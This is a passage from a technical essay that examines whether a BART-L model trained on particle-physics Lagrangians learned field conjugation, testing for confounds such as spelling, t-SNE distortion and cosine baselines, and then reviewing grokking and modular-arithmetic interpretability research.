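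Koay and colleagues submitted the July version to *SciPost Physics*. The journal's referee thought the "quantification of abstract similarity" was done particularly nicely and raised no questions about the embedding analysis. The journal's page lists the paper as "In refereeing" and shows no later version.

### Most of the axis comes from SU(3) and handedness

Koay and colleagues conjugated one label at a time to find out why fermions have a clearer axis than scalars. The table below shows each change for a left-handed quark with the labels (**3**, **2**, +1/3). It has no row for SU(2) because conjugation leaves that label unchanged.

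| Label changed | New field | Similarity among offsets of this kind | Alignment with full conjugation offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SU(3) | Left-handed (**3̄**, **2**, +1/3) | Sharp peak near 1 | Close |
| Handedness | Right-handed (**3**, **2**, +1/3) | Sharp peak near 1 | Close |
| Hypercharge | Left-handed (**3**, **2**, −1/3) | Broad | Weak, but not perpendicular |

Changing the SU(3) label moves the vector along nearly the same axis whatever the other labels are, and so does changing the handedness. These two axes also line up with each other. Reversing the hypercharge has a much less consistent effect. Koay and colleagues conclude that SU(3) and handedness are mainly responsible for the fermions' axis, while hypercharge adds variation. In the invented example, the shared 2 would come from SU(3) and handedness, and each field's separate 1 would come from its hypercharge. Scalars have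 no handedness, so they lack one of the two consistent components.

Koay and colleagues could test this explanation on scalars using the same vectors. Scalars that are SU(3) triplets should still have a fairly clear conjugation axis, while SU(3) singlets should have almost none, because conjugation changes only their hypercharge. About a third of all possible scalars are singlets. The published comparison separates scalars from fermions but does not subdivide the scalars.

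The breakdown also affects what it means to say the model learned conjugation. Conjugation reverses the hypercharge of nearly every field, since only one of the 111 possible hypercharges is zero, but this reversal is the part of the operation with the least consistent direction. Koay and colleagues suggest this is because hypercharge accounts for most of the variation among fields, which may make it hard for the model to separate a change of sign from the other differences. That fits the results for unreduced fractions, where the model seemed to have memorised combinations of familiar hypercharges.

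Handedness, by contrast, could help all the fermions' conjugation offsets line up. Every fermion changes handedness under conjugation, so a consistent direction from left-handed to right-handed fermions would contribute to every offset. The same direction would appear in the difference between a left-handed quark and a right-handed electron, which are not conjugates. The fermions do share an axis, but much of it may represent handedness more than conjugation.

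### Controls for small changes in spelling

Conjugating a field often changes very few tokens. To conjugate the scalar (**3**, **2**, +1/3), for example, it is enough to insert one minus sign before the 3 of SU(3) and another before the hypercharge. The offsets might therefore line up simply because the inputs differ by a small edit, or because they differ by a minus sign. In July, Koay and colleagues tested this with four kinds of control:

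| Control | Similarities between offsets |
|---|---|
| Random fields whose spellings differ in a minus sign, among other things | Broad, somewhat like other random fields |
| Random fields that differ in fewer than three tokens | Sharp peak at 0 |
| Random fields that differ in fewer than three tokens, including a minus sign | Sharp peak at 0 |
| A field before and after a minus sign is inserted or removed at random | Sharp peak at 0 |

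None of the controls produced a peak near 1. Koay and colleagues conclude that the conjugation axes are "learned transformations linked to physical properties" and don't come only from small edits. In January they had compared fields that differ in only a few tokens and found the same even distribution as for other random pairs.

The random minus signs are the most useful control. If the encoder responded to every minus sign in the same way, these offsets would point in the same direction, but they don't. The position of the sign must matter, as we would expect if the model distinguishes the sign of a hypercharge from the bar on a **3̄**. The controls don't rule out that a minus sign in one particular position could produce a consistent direction even if the model has no concept of conjugation.

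### The case that the model learned these concepts

Koay and colleagues' best argument is that nothing in the training asked for clusters or axes. They trained BART-L with cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability that the model gives to each correct output token:

loss = −Σₜ log p(correct token at position t)

The formula doesn't refer to groups, pairs of fields or the encoder's vectors. It doesn't even account for the fact that reordering a Lagrangian's terms leaves it unchanged. Koay and colleagues started from random weights, so no arrangement of the vectors could have come from earlier training on physics text.

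The input doesn't identify conjugates either. The token that marks a conjugated field appears only in the output. When the model receives (**3**, **2**, +1) in one example and (**3̄**, **2**, −1) in another, nothing in the input shows that the two fields are conjugates.

The encoder could have arranged the fields in any pattern from which the decoder could recover their labels, yet many pairs of fermion offsets lie close to a single axis. A plausible explanation is that this axis helps the model write Lagrangians. A field and its conjugate describe the same physics, and their Lagrangians differ essentially in which copy has the conjugation mark. If the encoder represents the two as approximate mirror images, the decoder may be able to use much of the same computation for both.

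This argument is stronger evidence that the model learned an arrangement than of what the arrangement is for. Although the loss has no term for conjugation, the model has to write conjugates in almost every training example, so some internal trace of the operation is not surprising. The cosine similarities measure only how the encoder's vectors are arranged, not how the decoder uses them.

A direct test would move a field's vector along the axis to the mirror-image position, leave the input unchanged, and see whether the model writes the Lagrangian as if it had received the conjugate. A fair test might also have to change the vectors for the field's other tokens, because the decoder could read the original labels from those.

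In the 2026 follow-up, *Steering in Theory Space*, Koay and colleagues did alter the model's activations. They used small sets of contrasting examples to find directions that lead from one kind of theory to another. Their success shows that directions inside BART-L can affect what it writes, but not that the conjugation axis is one of them.

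## Could the spelling of the fields, or the way the vectors are measured, produce the same patterns?

Koay and colleagues took all their baselines for the conjugation axis from the same trained model. They compared conjugate pairs with random pairs, random strings and small edits, but didn't repeat the comparison on an untrained model. Some of their patterns might therefore appear without any training on physics, because of how they measured the vectors or spelled the fields. They published enough detail to work out which patterns to expect from spelling alone, but didn't do so themselves. The arguments about spelling below are therefore inferences from their token rules and results, and nobody has yet checked them on the model.

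### What t-SNE keeps and what it loses

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, give the formula for the probability that t-SNE assigns to point j as a neighbour of point i:

p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

Here d_ij is the distance between the two points in the original space, and the sum runs over all points except i. The program sets the width σ_i separately for each point, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. It then averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) to get a single number p_ij for each pair. On the map, the corresponding number q_ij is proportional to 1/(1 + D_ij²), where D_ij is the distance on the map. The program moves the points around to make this sum as small as it can:

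Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

The sum becomes large when close neighbours end up far apart. Pairs that started far apart have a p_ij near zero, so their exact distance has little effect.

The first formula also discards any constant C added to every squared distance, because the top and bottom of the fraction both gain a factor of exp(−C/2σ_i²), which cancels. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between points in the same cluster and 4 between points in different clusters, so the distances are 1 and 2. Adding 96 makes the squared distances 97 and 100, and the distances about 9.85 and 10. t-SNE draws the same map, even though points in different clusters are now barely farther apart than points in the same cluster.

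Bergam and colleagues prove that every clustered dataset has such an "impostor", whose clusters can be as weak as we like but whose possible maps are exactly the same. They built one from gene-activity data on 2,638 cells. They also took 200 points that were all equally far apart, changed the distances by at most 1%, and got very different maps depending on the changes.

The clusters in the Lagrangian model may still be real. Bergam and colleagues review earlier proofs that t-SNE displays clusters that are well separated in the original space. But we can't tell from the map how well separated the scalars and fermions are. A silhouette score could measure this directly on the 1,024-dimensional vectors, by comparing each point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster.

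Directions on the map are even less reliable than distances. The formulas contain only distances between points, so offsets that are parallel in the original space may not be parallel on the map. Offsets can also line up on the map just because of how the fermion cluster is laid out. Every fermion's conjugation offset crosses between the left-handed and right-handed parts of the cluster. If those parts lie side by side, most of these offsets will point in roughly the same direction, even if each one ends at the wrong fermion.

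This affects the January test, in which Koay and colleagues calculated the offsets from the three-dimensional map. They also scaled each map vector to length 1 before subtracting, so the result depends on where the map's origin is. The t-SNE formulas don't fix an origin, since shifting the whole map changes none of its distances.

### How similar unrelated directions are

In d dimensions, the cosine similarity s of two random directions has a probability density proportional to

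(1 − s²)^((d − 3)/2)

In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so every value of s is equally likely, and |s| is spread evenly from 0 to 1. This is Archimedes' result that slices of a sphere with the same thickness have the same surface area. In 1,024 dimensions the exponent is 510.5, and the density falls steeply away from zero. The typical size of s is 1/√1024, or about 0.03, and only about one pair in 700 has |s| above 0.1.

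The even distribution for random fields in January is therefore pure chance and contains no information about the model.

The appendix of the July version still takes a flat distribution for random fields as evidence that the space has no preferred axis in general. In 1,024 dimensions, a flat distribution would instead mean that the offsets are concentrated in a few directions.

We can estimate how few dimensions are involved from the average of s². For random directions in d dimensions it is 1/d, or about 0.001 in 1,024 dimensions. For a flat distribution it is 1/3, the same as in three dimensions. Koay and colleagues describe the July distribution only as a broad plateau, but if it is close to flat, the differences between fields vary about as much as random directions in three dimensions. About one pair of random field offsets in five would then have a similarity above 0.8, which makes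 the peak near 0.8 for conjugation offsets much less impressive.

### What spelling alone would predict

In the model's input, conjugation consists entirely of adding and removing minus signs:

| Label | One form | Conjugate form |
|---|---|---|
| SU(3) | `SU3, 3` | `SU3, -, 3` |
| Hypercharge | `U1, 1, /, 3` | `U1, -, 1, /, 3` |
| Handedness | `HEL, 1, /, 2` | `HEL, -, 1, /, 2` |

Suppose the encoder did nothing except give each token a vector, which may depend on the label it belongs to, and add these vectors up. A field's vector would then be a sum of separate contributions:

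e(F) = spin + SU(3) + SU(2) + hypercharge + handedness

This is a crude model of a transformer, but it has some basis in how attention works. An attention layer outputs a weighted average of vectors that it computes from the tokens, and in an untrained network the weights are usually fairly even. The vectors that Koay and colleagues analysed belong to the start token, which gets all its information about the field through these averages.

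If we change only a field's SU(3) label and subtract the two vectors, every other contribution cancels, leaving the vector for a minus sign in the SU(3) label. That vector is the same for a quark as for a scalar with hypercharge 7/5, so all the SU(3) offsets lie on one axis, with a similarity of exactly 1. The same is true of handedness. Koay and colleagues found these two sharp axes, and the sum produces them without any group theory.

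The sum also wrongly predicts a sharp axis for hypercharge. If it held, reversing the sign would always add or remove the same minus-sign vector, but the measured offsets vary widely. The encoder must therefore combine the sign with the digits somehow.

Giving each of the 111 hypercharges its own vector, unrelated to the others, fixes this problem with the sum. The offset from 1/3 to −1/3 then has nothing in common with the offset from 7/5 to −7/5, so the revised sum gives sharp axes for SU(3) and handedness but none for hypercharge. It treats hypercharges as unrelated labels, which fits the evidence from unreduced fractions that the model memorised combinations of charges.

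The revised sum also explains why the July similarities have two peaks. Scalars that are SU(3) singlets have only a hypercharge offset, which is nearly perpendicular to most other offsets. The other fields' offsets also contain a part from SU(3) or handedness that many of them share. A mixture of both kinds gives one peak near 0 and another at a higher value. The sum doesn't determine the higher value, so only the existence of two peaks supports it.

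Spelling could explain the clusters as well, since fields that share more tokens end up closer together in a sum:

| Division on the t-SNE map | Difference in spelling |
|---|---|
| Scalars and fermions | `0` becomes `1, /, 2`, and `HEL, 1, /, 2` is added |
| Left-handed and right-handed fermions | One minus sign |
| Singlets and other fields | Singlets lack tokens such as `SU3, 3` |
| Integer and fractional hypercharges | Integers lack tokens such as `/, 3` |

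Scalars and fermions differ most in spelling, and they form separate clusters. Left-handed and right-handed fermions differ by one token and share a cluster. The division between integers and fractions has no physical meaning, but it makes sense if the vectors partly reflect which tokens are present.

The sum does not explain as easily why the SU(3) and handedness axes both align closely with the full conjugation offsets. If the two minus signs had unrelated vectors, the two axes would be perpendicular and could not both have a similarity above 0.71 with the full offset. Something in the trained model seems to have brought them closer together, so this is the best evidence that the axis reflects more than spelling.

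A shared axis has an odd consequence, though. Suppose that on this axis the SU(3) label contributes +3 for a triplet and −3 for an antitriplet, and that handedness contributes +2 for left and −2 for right. These are the positions of two fields and their conjugates:

| Field | Position | Position of conjugate |
|---|---|---|
| Left-handed triplet | 3 + 2 = 5 | −3 − 2 = −5 |
| Right-handed triplet | 3 − 2 = 1 | −3 + 2 = −1 |

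One fermion is ten units from its conjugate and the other only two. If the axis represented conjugation itself, there would be no reason for left-handed and right-handed quarks to differ so much. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the published distributions would not show this difference, but comparing the lengths of the offsets for the two groups would.

### Why the controls for small edits peak at zero

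The sum predicts a sharp axis for any edit that is the same every time. Koay and colleagues' controls for small edits pooled many different edits, so their peak at 0 may not count against this prediction.

The control, which uses pairs of random fields that differ in fewer than three tokens, could peak at 0 even if every kind of edit had its own consistent axis. The numerator of the hypercharge may change from 1 to 2 in one pair and from 4 to 7 in another. There are 36 possible changes from one digit to another in the numerator and 28 in the denominator, which makes 64 kinds of edit before counting changes to other labels or to two tokens at once. If these 64 kinds were equally common and their axes were all perpendicular to one another, two edits chosen at random would be of the same kind only once in 64 times, so more than 98% of the similarities would be 0.

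The same problem affects the randomly inserted minus signs. The scalar (**3**, **2**, +1/3) has eleven tokens, so there are twelve places to put a minus sign. Only two, before the SU(3) label and before the hypercharge, give a properly spelled field. If each place had its own axis, most pairs of insertions would still be nearly perpendicular.

The SU(3) test, by contrast, makes the same edit in the same part of every field. A fair control would also replace one particular token with another, always within the same label, and let only the rest of the field vary. For example, it could replace `SU2, 2` with `SU2, 3`, which turns every SU(2) doublet into a triplet. Conjugation never does this, and no symmetry of the Lagrangian exchanges doublets and triplets. If these offsets also had a similarity near 1, a sharp axis would be a common result of changing any label and would be weak evidence about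 conjugation.

### Conjugation as a reflection

Conjugating a field twice gives back the original, which a fixed shift cannot do. Suppose instead that a matrix R turns each field's vector into the vector of its conjugate, with all vectors measured from a suitable origin:

e(Fᶜ) = R e(F)

Applying R twice must change nothing, so R² = I, where I is the identity matrix. We can then split every vector into two parts with the matrices

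P₊ = (I + R)/2 and P₋ = (I − R)/2

The two parts add up to the original vector. R leaves the first part alone and reverses the second. The conjugation offset is therefore

e(F) − e(Fᶜ) = (I − R) e(F) = 2P₋ e(F)

The offset is twice the part of the field's vector that conjugation reverses. The offsets of all fields line up only if these reversed parts lie close to a single line.

A model can represent conjugation perfectly without meeting this condition. Imagine a 12-hour clock that shows each number m with two hands, one at an angle of 30m degrees from the horizontal and the other at 60m degrees. Replacing m by −m reflects both hands from top to bottom, so it reverses their heights. For m = 1 the heights are 0.50 and 0.87, and for m = 4 they are 0.87 and −0.87. The similarity between the two offsets is

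|0.50 × 0.87 − 0.87 × 0.87| / (1.00 × 1.22) ≈ 0.26

The reflection is exact for every number, yet these offsets are closer to perpendicular than to parallel. The missing hypercharge axis therefore doesn't rule out that BART-L has a consistent way to reverse a hypercharge, such as a reflection that involves many directions.

Finding a matrix R also would not prove that the model learned conjugation. In the revised sum, where each hypercharge has its own vector, conjugation swaps the vectors for **3** and **3̄**, for left and right, and for Y and −Y. As long as the label vectors are linearly independent, a single matrix R can make all these swaps. It reverses up to 57 directions: one for SU(3), one for handedness and 55 for the pairs of non-zero hypercharges.

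Researchers could fit R on fields with most of the hypercharges and test it on fields with the rest, to see whether the model has learned a sign rule or treats each hypercharge as a separate name. R should predict where the conjugate of an unfamiliar hypercharge lies much better than chance if the hypercharge vectors share a consistent rule for reversing signs, but not if they are unrelated.

Singlets provide another test. An SU(3) singlet is unchanged when we conjugate its SU(3) label, so a true reflection would put it midway between **3** and **3̄** along the SU(3) axis. If a field's vector were simply the sum of unrelated token vectors, the singlet would instead be at about the same point as the triplet along the minus sign's direction, because only the antitriplet has a minus sign. In Koay and colleagues' map, singlets are near the centre and other fields are towards the sides, which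 looks more like a reflection. However, positions on a t-SNE map are unreliable, so the comparison needs the original vectors.

### Where parallel offsets come from

Language researchers have also criticized the method of comparing offsets. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (Ri, 2023) cites Linzen (2016), Schluter (2018), and Fournier and Dunbar (2021), who reconsidered whether word analogies form parallelograms. In a parallelogram, the two offsets have the same direction and length. A weaker view requires only that the offsets be parallel, so their lengths can differ.

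Koay and colleagues introduce their test with the parallelogram equation, but cosine similarity measures only whether the offsets are parallel. Their test is stricter in one respect than the usual one for words, which counts an analogy as correct if "queen" is the nearest word to "king" − "man" + "woman". The nearest word can still be some distance away, so a model can pass the word test with offsets that aren't very parallel.

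Even when offsets are parallel, the cause may be simple. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and feminine or not. They assume that each attribute independently affects which words appear near each other. The probability of finding words i and j together is then a product with one factor per attribute:

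P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) × f₁(i, j) × f₂(i, j) × …

Some common methods build word vectors from the logarithm of P(i, j) / P(i)P(j). The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each word's vector becomes a sum of one contribution per attribute. Subtracting "man" from "king" then leaves only the contribution of royalty, and so does subtracting "woman" from "queen".

This is the additive sum again, but it comes from the statistics of the data instead of from spelling. A word such as "king" is a single token, so its spelling provides no information. Earlier work found that analogies survive when researchers remove from the text every co-occurrence of the pairs that illustrate them, such as "king" with "queen". Korchinski and colleagues explain that the other words still carry enough information about the attributes. One argument that BART-L has an abstract concept of conjugation is that nothing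 in the input identifies two fields as conjugates. Their explanation weakens that argument, because parallel offsets don't require such a link.

The fields suit this theory well, because Koay and colleagues assigned most of the fields' labels at random. But the theory is about vectors learned from which words occur together, whereas BART-L learned to produce an output from an input. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) studies that kind of training. It measures the cosine similarity between offsets for one concept in different contexts, which is almost the same quantity that Koay and colleagues measured.

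Their simplest case has objects with two shapes and two colours. They compare the offset from circle to square among red objects with the same offset among blue ones. For a linear network with one hidden layer, they prove that the similarity at the end of training is

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

ν_x measures how much the effect of shape depends on colour in the inputs, and it is zero if shape and colour contribute additively. ν_y measures the same thing in the target outputs. If either is zero, α is 1 and the offsets end up perfectly parallel.

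BART-L's inputs have separate tokens for separate labels, so ν_x is close to 0. The formula then predicts parallel offsets regardless of the target Lagrangians. If every field had its own opaque symbol, all the inputs would be equally different and ν_x would be 1, so any alignment would have to come from the Lagrangians. For example, ν_y = 1/4 would give α = 1/3 with opaque symbols but α = 1 with spelled-out labels.

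A transformer is much more complicated than this network, and Yang and colleagues note that offsets in real networks seldom become perfectly parallel. Still, they find that networks with ReLU, a common nonlinear component, depend even more on the inputs and less on the targets. BART-L uses GELU, a similar but smoother function, so the spelling of its inputs may matter a great deal.

Symmetries in the data can also shape the vectors directly. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains why language models arrange the months in a circle. How often two months appear together in text depends mainly on the time between them, so moving every month forward by the same amount leaves the statistics nearly unchanged. Karkada and colleagues prove that this symmetry produces circles in simple word-embedding models.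 At moderate embedding dimensions, the circle remains even when they remove every sentence that mentions two months, because many other words vary in frequency with the seasons.

A similar argument applies to reflections. In the sampled dataset, positive and negative hypercharges have the same range, and left-handed and right-handed fermions are equally likely. If **3** and **3̄** are also equally common, replacing every field by its conjugate leaves the statistics of the data unchanged. In the kind of model that Karkada and colleagues analyse, each coordinate of the vectors could then be chosen so that conjugation either preserves it or reverses its sign, which is the reflection R. The model would have learned a real regularity, but it could have done so from the statistics of the examples alone, without separately representing conjugation as an operation.

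### Tests on the released model

Koay and colleagues released BART-L's weights and training data, so other researchers could check most of these explanations. The simplest check is to repeat the whole analysis on an untrained copy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for such comparisons. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions with a standard analysis. The paper reports similar results for neural networks, including a simple probe that could partly tell positive from negative film reviews using the vectors of a language model with random weights. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes some false findings of this kind, but it is less likely to remove effects that are large compared with chance and no larger than in a randomised network.

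In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised language models with up to about seven billion parameters in three ways. They (1) used the weights from before training, (2) replaced the trained weights with random ones of the same mean and variance, and (3) did the same replacement but kept the trained token embeddings. In many settings, the random and trained versions received similar automatic scores for how interpretable their internal features were. For BART-L, the third method would separate the effect of the token embeddings from that of the layers above them.

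One random copy could be unusual, so the comparison needs several. *PhysSAE* (2026), which looks for physical concepts inside networks trained to solve equations, uses five untrained networks per equation, along with networks trained on other equations. It counts a result only if it exceeds 95% of those from the comparison networks. It also explains that shuffling the data is too weak a test because it destroys the smoothness that all the concepts share, so every smooth concept passes. The random strings of tokens in Koay and colleagues' July analysis have a similar weakness, because they lack the regular spelling that all fields share.

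If the untrained copies had equally sharp axes for SU(3) and handedness, the sharpness of those axes would not be evidence of learning. If the copies also had a sharp hypercharge axis, as the simple sum predicts, training would have blurred it, perhaps as the model learned to treat each hypercharge separately. If the SU(3) and handedness axes were perpendicular in the copies but aligned in BART-L, the alignment would have to come from training.

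A second set of tests would apply fixed edits to the trained model's inputs. Changing every SU(2) doublet to a triplet keeps the input properly spelled. Inserting a minus sign before every SU(2) label gives `SU2, -, 2`, which is meaningless and never occurs in the training data. Comparing these two edits with the SU(3) edit would show whether a sharp axis requires an edit that conjugation makes, one that the model has seen, or neither. Rewriting a hypercharge of 1/2 as 2/4 changes the spelling but not the field, so it would hardly move the vectors if they represented the hypercharge itself.

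The most demanding test would give each of the 2,997 possible fields an opaque name, such as F0481, with its own token. This would require training a new model, since the released one has no such tokens. Training the original took about a week on a single A100 processor. Freezing the released model and learning only the vectors for the new names would take less computation, but the frozen layers were trained on spelled-out labels and would tend to reproduce the old arrangement in the new vectors.

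The Lagrangians that the new model writes should also use the opaque names. If they still spelled out each field, the model could learn the labels by copying them. With opaque names in both the input and the output, it would have to infer a field's hypercharge mainly from the other fields that appear with it in allowed terms. The sampled dataset has about 70,000 Lagrangians with a three-field interaction, so each field would appear in roughly 70 of these interactions on average. If the model still placed conjugate fields as mirror images, minus signs in the input could not be the reason, because the opaque names would contain none.

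## What do the embeddings of a network trained on modular arithmetic contain?

Researchers who train networks on modular arithmetic usually represent each number with a token that shows nothing about its value, though Koay and colleagues did not do this for their fields. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on equations such as a + b = c modulo 97, giving each number a single token instead of writing it in digits. Any order among the trained embeddings must therefore have come from the equations.

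### Grokking

Power and colleagues withheld some of the equations from training and tested whether the network could fill them in. In their best-known run, they trained it on half of all divisions modulo 97. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 training steps, but its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance for 100,000 steps and came close to 100% only after about a million. They named this delayed generalisation grokking. It is typical when the training data are barely sufficient. With more data, accuracy on seen and unseen equations tends to rise together.

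This is an undemanding test of generalisation, but a look-up table of the training equations would fail it, so the network must have learned some regularity.

Power and colleagues drew a t-SNE map of the output-layer weights of a network trained on modular addition. The numbers formed a loop in which each step added 8. The map did not show the input embeddings, and t-SNE can distort shapes. Later researchers used Fourier analysis, which measures circular structure directly.

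### Waves in the embedding table

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and it grokked after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Each number has an embedding of 128 coordinates.

Listing one coordinate of the embedding for each number from 0 to 112 gives a sequence of 113 values. Fourier analysis splits this sequence into a constant and waves of 56 frequencies, where the wave of frequency k completes k cycles over the 113 numbers. Only six frequencies were significantly strong in the trained table, whereas all of them are about equally strong in a random one.

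A cosine wave and a sine wave of the same frequency together put the numbers on a circle. The number a is at the point

(cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p))

where p is the modulus. Each frequency has its own circle in its own plane, with the numbers in a different order. These circles match the clock's irreducible representations, which is the starting point for extending the analysis to other groups.

The two axes of a circle don't have to be two of the 128 coordinates. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) point out that the table contains waves of many heights and starting points. They conclude that the table holds scaled projections of the rotation matrices rather than the matrices themselves.

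### Adding 5 and 4 on a seven-hour clock

Nanda and colleagues found that the later layers add two numbers by adding their angles. Take p = 7 and k = 1, so that each hour is 51.4 degrees. The embeddings of 5 and 4 then contain these values:

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| 4 | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |

The network has to get from these four values to the cosine and sine of the combined angle. The addition formulas from trigonometry do this by multiplying:

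cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = 0.88 + 0.10 = 0.97 (after rounding)

The point (−0.22, 0.97) is at 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2.

The last step gives every possible answer c a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

This is 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. The network adds up these scores for all its frequencies, with a weight for each, and chooses the answer with the highest total. With equal weights, the scores for 5 + 4 are:

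| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

A single frequency ranks the right answer first, but only with a score of 1.00 against 0.62 for the next-best answer. Different wrong answers score highly at other frequencies, so their scores cancel when the frequencies are added together, while the right answer scores 1 at every frequency.

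With a larger modulus, one frequency isn't enough in practice. For p = 113, the right answer would score only 0.0015 higher than the best wrong answer, and small errors in the network could easily reverse the order. Nanda and colleagues' network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

McCracken and colleagues estimate how many frequencies a network needs if they are chosen at random. For a modulus n, about ln n frequencies (4.7 for n = 113) give a 50% chance that the right answer scores higher than every wrong one by at least 0.15 per frequency. They also trained networks with moduli from 3 to 4,999 and found that the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus.

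### Removing frequencies

This shows only that the table contains waves and that they could be used to add. To test whether the network uses them, Nanda and colleagues altered its internal values and measured the loss. Guessing at random among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas in sines and cosines of one frequency each | 0.00000025 |
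| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' output that carry the five frequencies | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

The last row is the most important because the network does worse than random guessing without those ten directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine of each of the five frequencies. Removing any one of these frequencies from the scores also significantly increased the loss.

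Deleting everything else slightly reduced the loss, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. The improvement matters little in practice because the network was already almost perfect, but it means that no second method was contributing to the answers.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) altered the embedding table itself, rather than the neurons or the scores as in the experiments above. They used a similar transformer that adds modulo 59. They kept the six directions in which the embeddings varied most, which contain three circles, and deleted the other 122. Accuracy stayed at 100%.

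The network's embeddings have the structure of the clock, and its answers depend on that structure. The evidence for this is much stronger than any published for the conjugation axis in the Lagrangian model. Even so, the embedding table is an imperfect guide to the computation, because later layers make significant use of only five of the six frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in it.

### The circles form before the accuracy rises

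Once they knew which frequencies the finished network used, Nanda and colleagues could look for them in copies saved during training. They removed the five frequencies from each copy and measured how much worse it did on the training data. They also removed everything else and measured how well the five frequencies did alone. Training had three phases:

1. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training sums and made no use of the five frequencies.
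2. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, it came to rely on them more and more, while its accuracy on unseen sums stayed low.
3. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the memorised answers faded and accuracy on unseen sums jumped.

The jump in accuracy is therefore the late result of a gradual change. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks the network's weights. Memorising thousands of separate sums takes larger weights than computing them with a few waves, so weight decay favours the waves once both methods give the right answers. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a similar explanation, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one. That theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on too little data.

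*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) supports this with a simulation that starts after the network has memorised its training data. The training loss is exactly zero throughout, but circles and delayed generalisation still appear as the weights shrink.

Weight decay may not be the only cause. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, but Power and colleagues did not use it in their million-step run. They trained on small random batches, whereas Nanda and colleagues used all the training data at every step, so the randomness of the batches may have had an effect similar to that of weight decay.

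*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that in studies of modular addition, the last layer usually becomes visibly organised before the embeddings settle. Someone who inspected only the embedding table partway through training could miss structure that the network already had.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong and colleagues found that two networks can have the same circles but combine them differently. The method described above, which they called the clock, requires the network to multiply values from one embedding by values from the other. Attention can do this because it multiplies vectors by weights that depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues also trained a transformer with constant attention weights. This transformer can only add the two embeddings before passing them to the neurons, but it still learned circles and reached 100% accuracy.

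They called its method the pizza, because it works inside the circle instead of on the edge. It starts with the point halfway between the two embeddings. On the seven-hour clock with k = 1, four pairs of numbers add up to 2, and their midpoints are:

| Pair | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 51° | 1.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 51° | 0.62 |
| 4 and 5 | 231° | 0.90 |
| 3 and 6 | 231° | 0.22 |

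The directions 51° and 231° are opposite, so all four midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each of the seven answers has its own line, and the lines divide the circle into slices, like a pizza. The network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint.

To treat the two halves of a line alike, it needs something like an absolute value, which ordinary neurons can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues give the approximation

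|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

where t is the direction of the midpoint. Doubling 231.4 degrees gives 462.9, which is the same as the 102.9 degrees for the number 2. The network can therefore get the combined angle without multiplying the embeddings together.

The drawback is that some midpoints are close to the centre, where all the lines meet. The pizza's score for an answer c is the clock's score multiplied by an extra factor:

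|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

For k = 1 the factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6, so the second sum is much easier to get wrong. Other frequencies make up for this. For k = 2, for example, the factor for 3 + 6 is 0.90. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the pizza network's embeddings to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. Accuracy was 91.4% with three circles and 100% with six.

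They used two measurements to tell the methods apart:

| Measurement | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of a score with respect to the first and second embeddings. A pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the same change to either has the same effect. In a clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the value of the other. Distance irrelevance is low if the right answer's score depends mainly on a − b, as the pizza's extra factor implies, and closer to 1 if it doesn't.

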